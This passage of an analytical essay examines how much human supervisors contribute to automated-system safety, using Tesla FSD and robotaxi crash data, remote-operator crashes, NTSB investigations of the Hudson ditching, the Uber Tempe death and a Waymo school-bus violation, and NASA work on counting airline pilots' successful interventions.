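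Tesla concedes part of this. Its dashboard doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation within each type of road, and Tesla calls the results "observational associations". The FSD group also contains only cars with the company's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes older ones. One of the studies compares lane changes only among Hardware 4 cars whose owners had turned on the FSD option, and finds 99% fewer minor collisions on highways and 95% fewer elsewhere. This largely answers the objection about different owners, at least for lane changes, though the owners still chose when to engage the software.

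The mix of roads also affects trends. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, treats a recent fall in miles per collision as evidence that FSD is deteriorating. But it also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. Such a shift would shorten the average distance between collisions even if the collision rate on each type of road stayed the same.

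A perfect randomised trial of FSD against manual driving would settle all these objections, but it would still measure the software together with an attentive owner. Tesla acknowledges this on its dashboard. It credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the camera that checks whether the driver is watching, and it calls judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone "a fundamental mischaracterization". Joint performance is the right thing to measure for a regulator deciding whether to allow FSD with a driver. But some of Tesla's supporting evidence counts against using the same record to justify removing the driver. For instance, Tesla reports that FSD users show a third as many signs of fatigue on highways as manual drivers, and more alert owners probably prevent more crashes.

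### From a supervised record to a decision on autonomy

If takeovers cause no crashes and the supervised system crashes once per million miles, the masking formula from the Waymo case gives its crash rate without a supervisor. That rate is one per 500,000 miles if the supervisor catches half of the would-be crashes, and one per 100,000 miles if the supervisor catches 90%.

On the same mix of roads, FSD with its driver has 51% as many major collisions as manually driven Teslas. By the formula, the software alone is worse than a person driving if owners prevent more than 49% of the major collisions it would otherwise have. Waymo's operators in Phoenix prevented an estimated 59% of contacts of all kinds, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to estimate what share of major collisions Tesla owners prevent.

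Tesla has not published how often its robotaxi monitors intervene. Its dashboard cites a falling disengagement rate among owners, but the fatigue study it gives as the source doesn't contain that rate. Fortune (2025) describes a tracker on which volunteers log problems as they drive. In mid-2025 it showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. If one in 1,000 of those would otherwise have been a major collision, the software alone would have had one about every 320,000 miles, and owners would have been preventing 94% of them. If the fraction was one in 10,000, the software alone would have had one about every 2.1 million miles, and owners would have been preventing 61%. Manually driven Teslas on FSD's mix of roads have a major collision every 2.5 million miles. The volunteers may not be typical, but the larger problem is that the fraction is unknown, and the software's estimated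 collision rate differs more than sixfold between these two cases.

Tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to an official intervention rate. Trained drivers took FSD on 611 runs around routes that Tesla had chosen for their difficulty. Each crossing, roundabout or traffic light was a separate test, which the software failed if the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal. Tesla reports a pass rate of over 99% and no safety-critical events. It also reports 2,267 failures in about 233,000 tests, or nearly four per run, on runs that averaged 23 miles. One intervention may count as several failures, for instance at a crossing with traffic lights. There may have been no safety-critical events because none of the failures was dangerous, or because the drivers intervened in time. Tesla could find out by replaying the interventions in simulation, as Waymo did.

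In a second European result, Tesla's test drivers drove about 1.0 million miles with FSD without a collision. The same programme recorded about 2.0 million miles of manual driving, also without a collision, so the software may have been redundant for these drivers. At the collision rates of ordinary European owners driving manually, only about one collision would be expected in the FSD miles.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to reach safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek. He had earlier put the figure at 6 billion. The extra miles may well improve the software as training data, but they add very little evidence about whether the driver can be safely removed. They make the estimate of the software and driver's joint performance more precise but leave the catch rate as unknown as before.

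### Taking the monitors out

Unlike the owners' record, the robotaxi service includes driving both with and without a supervisor in the car. In effect, Tesla has run an unplanned study of removing oversight.

The robotaxis' crash rate with monitors was steady for the first half-year. ArenaEV reported four crashes in the first 250,000 miles, or one every 62,500. By mid-January 2026 there had been 14 in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, according to Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. The "4x" compares this rate with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to the robotaxis because Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph), whereas the robotaxi reports include a pedicab clipping a mirror and a tyre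 touching a kerb at 2 mph.

Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes between then and the end of September in companies' reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It puts the distance driven at nearly 2 million miles, or one crash every 83,000 miles. The crash rate therefore seems to have dropped by about a third when the monitors left.

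Other evidence broadly supports both numbers. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* goes through every NHTSA report up to March 2026 and finds a monitor in the car each time. This fits with Motorhead, where the first driverless crash is in May. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, gives 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. The fleet was growing quickly by then. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, 438,000 of them in Austin. Subtracting the first two and a half weeks of October leaves a little under 2 million miles through the end of September.

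The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on only 14 crashes with monitors and 24 without, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 65% to a rise of about a third. Five more crashes with monitors after mid-January are left out of the rate because there is no matching mileage. The improvement also came too late to be explained by the start of driverless service. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That means there were 18 crashes in roughly the first million miles, or one every 56,000, which is practically the same rate as with monitors. Almost all of the improvement comes from September, when the cars had six crashes in nearly another million miles.

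Even if the rates with and without monitors were equal, the monitors could still have been useful, because the driving was different. Electrek reported that early unsupervised service consisted of one car at a time in a small part of the Austin area. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be unsupervised by 20 August, but the software was newer by then. Meanwhile, people stayed in the cars for some of the harder driving, which could make the unsupervised rate look better. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes eight crashes in two months involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The four driverless crashes happened at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

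The crash reports also leave out any collisions the monitors prevented. Of the 17 crashes up to March, seven involved another road user hitting a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In one more, a car reversed into a Tesla, and in another, a dog ran into a Tesla's path. In six, the Tesla hit a fixed or parked object, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or a wooden pole. In the other two, a remote operator was driving. If Tesla's monitors were preventing collisions at intersections, as Waymo's operators did in Phoenix, these reports would not show it.

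### A comparison that would settle it

Tesla could measure the monitors' contribution by putting monitors back in some cars, chosen at random at the start of each shift. All the cars would run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, and Tesla would count every contact the same way. The cost would be mainly wages, since the cars already drive without monitors.

If the cars alone have 12 contacts per million miles and monitors prevent half of them, each group would need to drive about 4 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At October's pace, the fleet could cover both groups' miles in about 15 weeks. Detecting the same proportional difference for a type of severe crash that happens once per million miles would take about 50 million miles per group. Tesla could provide some evidence on severe crashes sooner by publishing its former monitors' interventions,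 with simulations of what the cars would have done without them.

Without such a trial, a breakdown by type of crash would be more informative than the total. If monitors had been preventing a particular kind of collision, it should have become more common after they left. The few driverless crashes with public descriptions don't suggest such an increase. In May 2026 a driverless car turning into a parking lot in Dallas hit a metal chain across the entrance, as a car with a monitor had in Austin the previous September.

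### Zero notable incidents

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in July 2026 that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". If incidents occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λ = 3.0/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Even if there had been no incidents of any kind in 380,000 miles, the rate could therefore have been as high as 7.9 per million miles, or one per 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

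In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about a quarter of the time. If "notable" means that somebody was hurt, Tesla's cars could have had twice the human rate of injury crashes and still have had a 5% chance of having none over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that they were safer than human drivers would have taken about 800,000 miles without an injury.

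Motorhead counted six driverless crashes in May and June alone, which is already one every 63,000 miles. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes four crashes from those months. Most were trivial, but in June an SUV reversed into a robotaxi with a passenger on board, and the robotaxi had to be towed. Other drivers caused two of the four. Elluswamy's statement may be defensible under some definition of "notable", but Tesla would have to give that definition before anyone could compare the figure with another driver's record.

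The October report is much better evidence. According to DoNews, Tesla claims no injuries and no airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles, while police data suggest that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If nine is the right expectation, the chance of seeing none is about one in 8,000. Motorhead reports one driverless crash by September that put somebody in hospital. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because they use different definitions. Even with one injury crash, the upper end of the 95% interval for the expected number is 5.57, well below nine. The cars seem to have injured fewer people than human drivers would have, provided that the human figure comes from similar streets and speeds. A monitor might have made them safer still.

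### When the driver was somewhere else

Even without a monitor in the car, Tesla allows employees to steer, brake and accelerate it remotely. Waymo says that its remote staff only advise the software. Motorhead finds five crashes in the NHTSA reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors. It finds no such crashes among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

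Three of the five have detailed public accounts, and all three began with a car that needed help. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so the monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

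These crashes happened because a human took over. In the masking formula they belong to h, the term that was zero in Phoenix. The size of h is hard to compare with the good that remote operators do, because Tesla doesn't disclose how many interventions go well. An intervention that goes well produces no crash report, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision is true by definition.

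Until May 2026 outsiders could not have separated these crashes from the others. Tesla had withheld the written account in every report as confidential business information, which no other company did. That left only the coded fields, which were misleading. All five reports list the automated system's status as "verified engaged", although their written accounts describe a person driving. A separate field records who the driver or operator was. Tesla first entered "Remote" there for the Houston crash, after leaving remote operators out of that field in the two earlier cases. Judging by Motorhead's count, it has used the code in both cases since.

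An analyst who relies on the "engaged" field will blame the software for all five crashes. Attributing the three most recent ones to the human operators instead lowers the driverless count from 24 to 21, or one crash every 95,000 miles. But this correction gives the software a little too much credit, because in four of the five accounts the operator was involved only because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A car that gets stuck and gets out safely with remote help needed a human just as much, but it does not appear in the crash data.

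## Three accident investigations: the Hudson, Tempe and Austin

Tesla's remote-driving crashes looked like software failures until outsiders could read the written accounts. The most detailed US accounts of single accidents come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. The NTSB can often establish what the human and the machine each did, and when, to within a fraction of a second. Its reports are much less clear about how much each affected the outcome.

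### How the board works

Investigators start with the recorders. An airliner has one for cockpit sound and another for speeds, control positions and engine data, while a self-driving car keeps logs of what its sensors and software recorded. Investigators combine these with radar or video into a single timeline. They then test what else could have happened, using a flight simulator or a reconstruction of the software's decisions. Companies and unions with a stake in the result take part because they have the expertise. The board then adopts a probable cause, a list of contributing factors and recommendations, which regulators can reject.

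The board does not assign percentages to causes. It lists a contributing factor the same way whether the factor may have made the accident ten times as likely or only slightly more likely. This suits the board's purpose of preventing accidents. US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

An investigation normally starts only after an injury, serious damage or a near miss. Pilots also correct problems on flights that end uneventfully, but those corrections don't lead to an NTSB report. Accident reports therefore record many of supervisors' failures and few of their successes.

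### Three and a half minutes

The landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River received a full investigation, which is rare for an event that people remember as a success. It qualified because it badly damaged the aircraft and seriously injured five people.

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, just after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two birds weighing about 8 pounds each, and the engines lost almost all their thrust. Within about ten seconds, Captain Chesley Sullenberger switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. He then took the controls from First Officer Jeffrey Skiles, who began working through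 the checklist for a double engine failure.

That checklist was three pages long, and Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. Skiles never got beyond the first of its three parts. Sullenberger told air traffic control that they were turning back, but half a minute later he said they might end up in the river. He committed to the river a little over two minutes after the bird strike, having also considered and rejected Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. The plane landed on the water about 75 seconds later, and everyone survived.

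Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit without waiting for the checklist, where it was the eleventh step. The crew got only as far as the ninth. The NTSB found that if he hadn't started it, the flight computers would have left their normal mode and the aircraft would have lost some of its automatic protections. What the computers did in the last few seconds therefore depended on his early decision to start the unit, and an ablation that removed that decision would also have removed part of the machine's contribution.

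### The last 150 feet

The A320 is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal mode, the computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits, a feature called flight-envelope protection. One limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

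Flight 1549 was flying slowly enough to trigger this protection from about 150 feet down to the water. Sullenberger began pulling the stick back at about 100 feet to raise the nose and soften the landing, a manoeuvre called a flare. For roughly the last two seconds he held the stick as far back as it would go, which he could do without risking a stall.

But the computers also weakened the effect of his input. The plane hit the water at an angle of attack of 13–14°, below the 17.5° maximum for its weight and configuration, while still descending at 12.5 feet per second. The impact broke open the rear fuselage, and the incoming water made the rear slide-rafts unusable. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed, but recommended teaching pilots that it could weaken the effect of their input. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, writes in *Airbus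 SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The plane was in this position because it was too slow. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB attributed this partly to the captain's workload and stress, but the automation also contributed. Terrain warnings override the A320's spoken low-speed warning, and 15 terrain alerts sounded on the way down, with no low-speed warning. The automation therefore suppressed a warning that might have prevented the captain's error, then kept that error from causing a stall but made the landing harder.

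To measure the protections' net effect, an evaluator would need to simulate the same descent with them switched off. Airbus simulated the last 300 feet, but only to show how the system had behaved. Investigators put far more effort into working out whether the plane could have reached a runway.

### Could the plane have reached a runway?

In April 2009, pilots at the Airbus training centre in Toulouse flew the emergency in a simulator. They knew exactly what was about to happen, and they turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. The results below leave out five runs with poor data or simulator faults.

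| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The investigators also tried a return to LaGuardia's runway 13 with a 35-second delay, to allow time for a crew to understand what had happened and decide what to do, but the attempt failed.

MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that, according to the tests, Sullenberger could have made it back to LaGuardia. This is true of a pilot who knew at once that neither engine would recover. The article also reported Airbus's view that a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. The two claims are compatible because testing an immediate turn shows what the aircraft could physically do, not whether the captain chose well. A fair test of his judgment has to give the simulated pilot no more knowledge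 or time than he had.

One failed run is weak evidence about the effect of the delay, but the case for ditching in the river doesn't depend much on it. Even with perfect foresight and the most favourable runway, two of seven attempts failed, and any delay could only have made the odds worse. A failed attempt to reach LaGuardia could also have killed people on the ground, since the direct route crossed Manhattan. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

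Another set of simulations gives some evidence of how exceptional the flying was. Pilots tried 12 times to touch down on water at the shallow angle that the aircraft's certification assumed, about half a degree below horizontal. Only one attempt, by an Airbus test pilot, succeeded. The other 11 touched down at between 1.5° and 3.6°. Sullenberger's angle was 3.4°, near the steep end of this range, but the simulator pilots expected to ditch from the start and knew that nobody would die if they failed.

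### Credit for the aircraft

The NTSB named the birds as the probable cause of the accident. Its list of what helped people survive begins with the crew's decisions and teamwork, and includes the cabin crew's evacuation and the rescuers who happened to be close by. The list also includes the fact that the plane happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, which this route did not require. About 64 people used its forward slide-rafts. Flight-envelope protection is not on the list, but a separate finding credits the captain with having kept it available.

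William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, thought the aircraft deserved more recognition. His book *Fly by Wire* (2009) praised the aircraft's engineers, and he told TIME that the plane was "a particularly easy airplane to fly" because it holds whatever attitude the pilot sets. He found it odd that the crew never mentioned this in public. Sullenberger replied that the book "greatly overstates how much it mattered" (Negroni, 2009, *Sullenberger Takes Issue With New Book*). He thought the landing would have turned out the same in a more conventional Boeing. Skiles only shrugged when asked whether fly-by-wire had helped (Phelps, *Famous Name in Aviation Literature Addresses Hudson Ditching*).

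Both men thought the pilots would probably have succeeded without the technology; Langewiesche said so to TIME. If that were certain, both the ablation and the Shapley value would give flight-envelope protection no credit, since it could not have landed the plane without a pilot. Langewiesche's argument works better as a claim about probabilities. Suppose that a good crew would survive this emergency 90% of the time in a conventional aircraft and 95% of the time in an A320. Then the pilots would probably have succeeded anyway, but the technology would still have halved the risk of disaster.

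Nobody has measured those probabilities, and the net effect could be negative. Dan Sicchio, who represented the pilots' union in the investigation, told Negroni that some aspects of the control system had helped Sullenberger and others had hindered him. The final report supports both claims.

### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's logs and a camera that faced the operator:

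| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
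| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, in the path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software ignored an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

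Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It was meant to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause, it would have hit her at under 20 mph.

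The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled these in self-driving mode to keep them from interfering with Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. In the Parasuraman experiments, operators became worse at noticing failures after about 20 minutes, and this car had been driving itself for 19. But Vasquez had been distracted throughout the trip, so fading vigilance doesn't fully explain her inattention.

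Either Vasquez's attention or Volvo's automatic braking would therefore probably have saved Herzberg, so a purely counterfactual test can't rank one above the other. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

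In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." By her definition, it occurs when people hold a human responsible for the behavior of a system that the human had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Its main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

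Tempe partly fits the theory. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was sitting in the car, although other people had turned off the emergency brakes, programmed the one-second pause and removed the second operator. The theory fits less well on control, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and it was her job to watch the road. The NTSB also discussed Uber and Arizona at length, so the blame did not all fall on her. Tempe is better evidence that the nearest human gets too much of the blame than that the human is blameless.

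An experiment gives this version of the claim some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two drivers made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, as happened in Tempe, people blamed the machine less.

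Elish and Tim Hwang called an earlier paper on automation in aviation *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015). The second half of the title describes Tempe well, but after the Hudson landing the public praised the captain and hardly noticed the automation. If these two cases were typical, the nearest human would get too much of both the credit and the blame.

But experiments with chatbots have had a different result. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) asked about 1,800 people in four countries to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful text with an AI system. People generally gave the user more credit for helpful text when the system had been trained on the user's own writing than when it was a standard one. The kind of system made no significant difference to blame for harmful text, with a partial exception in China. Credit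 therefore seems to depend more than blame does on how much of the work looks like the human's own.

This could also explain the public praise after the Hudson landing. Landing an airliner on a river visibly takes skill, while almost nobody could see what the computers did. A supervisor who mostly watches and only occasionally intervenes may get little credit for good outcomes and much of the blame for bad ones. Nobody has tested this directly on supervisors, and one famous flight is weak evidence, but the possibility is a reason not to use public praise or blame as evidence of what the human or the system contributed.

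### Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car, whose nearest human supervisor was in another state, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

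The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Until the agent answered, the machine was doing better than four human drivers. It would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered correctly, so this violation belongs to h in the masking formula, the harm that happens only because a human steps in. But the agent was involved only because the software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, even though its lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended.

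The NTSB's preliminary report names no probable cause. Two days after it came out, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The agent's answer was wrong, but the headline presented one fact from a timeline as an official finding of cause, much as Elish would predict.

One agent's mistake also can't explain the whole pattern. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said it had updated the software on every affected car by mid-November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. In November 2026 the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened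 after it. The NTSB is also investigating a later case in Austin, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

NHTSA describes the defect as cars passing a school bus after slowing or stopping, as one did on 12 January. It is unclear how many of the other cars had also sent a request to an agent. If most had, Waymo needs to improve its agents' answers or the way its cars use them. If few had, the fault is mainly in the software, and better agents would make little difference.

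### How often the cars ask for help

Waymo's driverless record therefore also reflects the work of both the cars and the people who respond to their requests for guidance. To find out how much those people contribute, Senator Edward Markey wrote in February 2026 to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published on 31 March, reports that all seven refused to say how often their remote staff help the cars.

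The seven companies said their cars drive themselves and remote staff only advise them, except at Tesla, where staff can drive the car at up to 10 mph. All seven also said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate", and Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

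The Austin case shows the limits of this safeguard. A car can reject bad advice only if it can detect the error independently, and it asks for help mostly when it is unsure. The safeguard should work well against an instruction to drive into a wall, since the sensors can detect the wall. It is weakest on questions of interpretation, such as whether a bus's signals are active, and the car most needs human help with those questions.

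A slow connection seems unlikely to explain the wrong answer, though Markey's report suggests it may. Waymo gave its average delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those overseas, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The report's other suggestion, that the agent had no US driving licence, also seems unlikely, because the agents without one work abroad and this one was in Michigan.

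The report also argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but that depends on the kind of help. Most takeovers by Waymo's test drivers in Phoenix did not prevent a collision, and most requests for remote help may matter just as little. Several of the companies said their cars can usually pull over or stop somewhere safe if nobody answers. If so, removing the remote staff would mostly result in stranded cars and blocked lanes.

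A count of requests would help, but it would have the same weaknesses as California's old disengagement count. Companies could learn more by replaying a random sample of requests in simulation, once with the agent's answer, once with a wrong answer and once with no answer. The runs without an answer would estimate what the cars would do alone. The runs with wrong answers would test the companies' claim that their cars reject bad advice. The request from East Oltorf Street in Austin would be a good one to include.

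## Airline pilots: counting interventions and testing flight with one pilot

On a normal airline flight, two pilots supervise an autopilot that does most of the flying. There are no good public figures on how often the pilots prevent an accident, just as nobody outside the robotaxi companies knows how often remote staff help their cars. Accident figures are easier to find. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, so it can look as if removing the humans would prevent most of them. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) gives the example of Uber, which argued in 2016 that air taxis would be safest if they reached full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

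### The flights that did not crash

The 80% figure covers only flights that ended in accidents. To find out whether pilots make flying safer, an evaluator also needs to know how many flights would have ended in accidents without them. Those flights land normally, so nobody investigates them.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a problem from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that armour should go where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Allied planners had wanted to put it where the returning aircraft had the most holes. Wald had data only from the planes that survived, but accident investigators have the opposite problem, because their sample leaves out almost every flight that people kept safe.

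Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA, has used a thought experiment to show how many successful interventions by pilots could be missing from accident data. Boeing counted about 244 million departures and 388 accidents for commercial jets worldwide from 2007 to 2016. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it played a part in about 310. Holbrook then assumes that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which is about 48.8 million flights.

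| | People played an identified part | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 310 (human error) | 78 |
| No accident | 48.8 million (pilots managed a malfunction) | 195.2 million |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 flights on which pilots dealt with a malfunction for each accident involving human error.

The 20% comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the FAA on cockpit automation. Holbrook and Null trace it to observations of crews on ordinary flights. The figure covers only flights with a malfunction that the crew had to deal with, so it leaves out flights on which the pilots' main contribution was to avoid a storm or another aircraft. As NASA describes it, the figure also has no threshold for severity. A minor fault that a pilot fixed with one switch could count as much as an engine failure, and Holbrook and colleagues write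 that crews recover "seamlessly in most cases".

### What the 157,000 can show

The thought experiment doesn't show that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause, because it doesn't estimate how many of the 48.8 million flights would have had an accident if the pilots hadn't managed the malfunction. Many would probably have landed safely even if the pilots had ignored the fault, and on others the automation might have handled it.

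The number is more useful as a break-even point. Suppose all 310 accidents would have been avoided with no people to make the errors. Removing the pilots would still have increased the total number of accidents if the aircraft alone had crashed on more than one in 157,000 flights with a malfunction.

The masking formula gives the same threshold in another form. Of the 388 accidents over the ten years, 310 belong to h, the harm that happens only because of the humans. The other 78 are accidents the pilots failed to prevent. If pilots prevent a share q of the accidents that the aircraft alone would have, the aircraft alone would have had 78/(1 − q) accidents. That equals 388 when q is 80%. If q is 99%, it is 7,800, or 20 times the actual number.

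Counting all 310 as harm done by humans favors the machine, because human error includes failing to rescue an aircraft from a fault that began elsewhere, and removing the pilot doesn't remove the fault. The 80% is also the top of a range. NASA's simulator papers cite a lower figure for flight crews, who contribute to just over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. Using 60% would lower the break-even catch rate to 60%.

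Holbrook is therefore right that accident statistics can't justify removing pilots, but we can't tell from the same numbers how many pilots an aircraft needs. The 20% figure counts malfunctions that a crew managed together, and one pilot might have managed many of them just as well. BALPA, the British pilots' union, cites Holbrook's work while promoting the "Safety Starts with 2" campaign.

### Recording what pilots do right

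A better estimate would need data on what pilots do on uneventful flights. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, says the existing data are largely unused. The 2019 NASA team looked for such data in interviews, safety reports and aircraft flight records.

In the interviews, airline pilots and tower controllers could describe specific occasions when they had adapted to a problem or prevented one. They said such occasions seldom reach a safety database because people in these jobs see adapting to small disturbances as ordinary work that doesn't need to be reported. NASA's reporting system was receiving nearly 2,000 reports a week, but aviation reporting systems mainly collect events that made a flight less safe. Observers who ride along on normal flights do record what crews did well, but only as free text, which is hard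 to analyze in bulk.

Flight records are more objective. The team found two flights on which the crew avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet, one by resetting the selected speed during the approach and the other by slowing the descent. The team also scored the warning signs of excess speed throughout the flight. Comparing the score before and after the crew acts comes close to the counterfactual an evaluator wants. But being too fast at 1,000 feet rarely leads to an accident, so an evaluator would still need to estimate how many accidents such corrections prevent.

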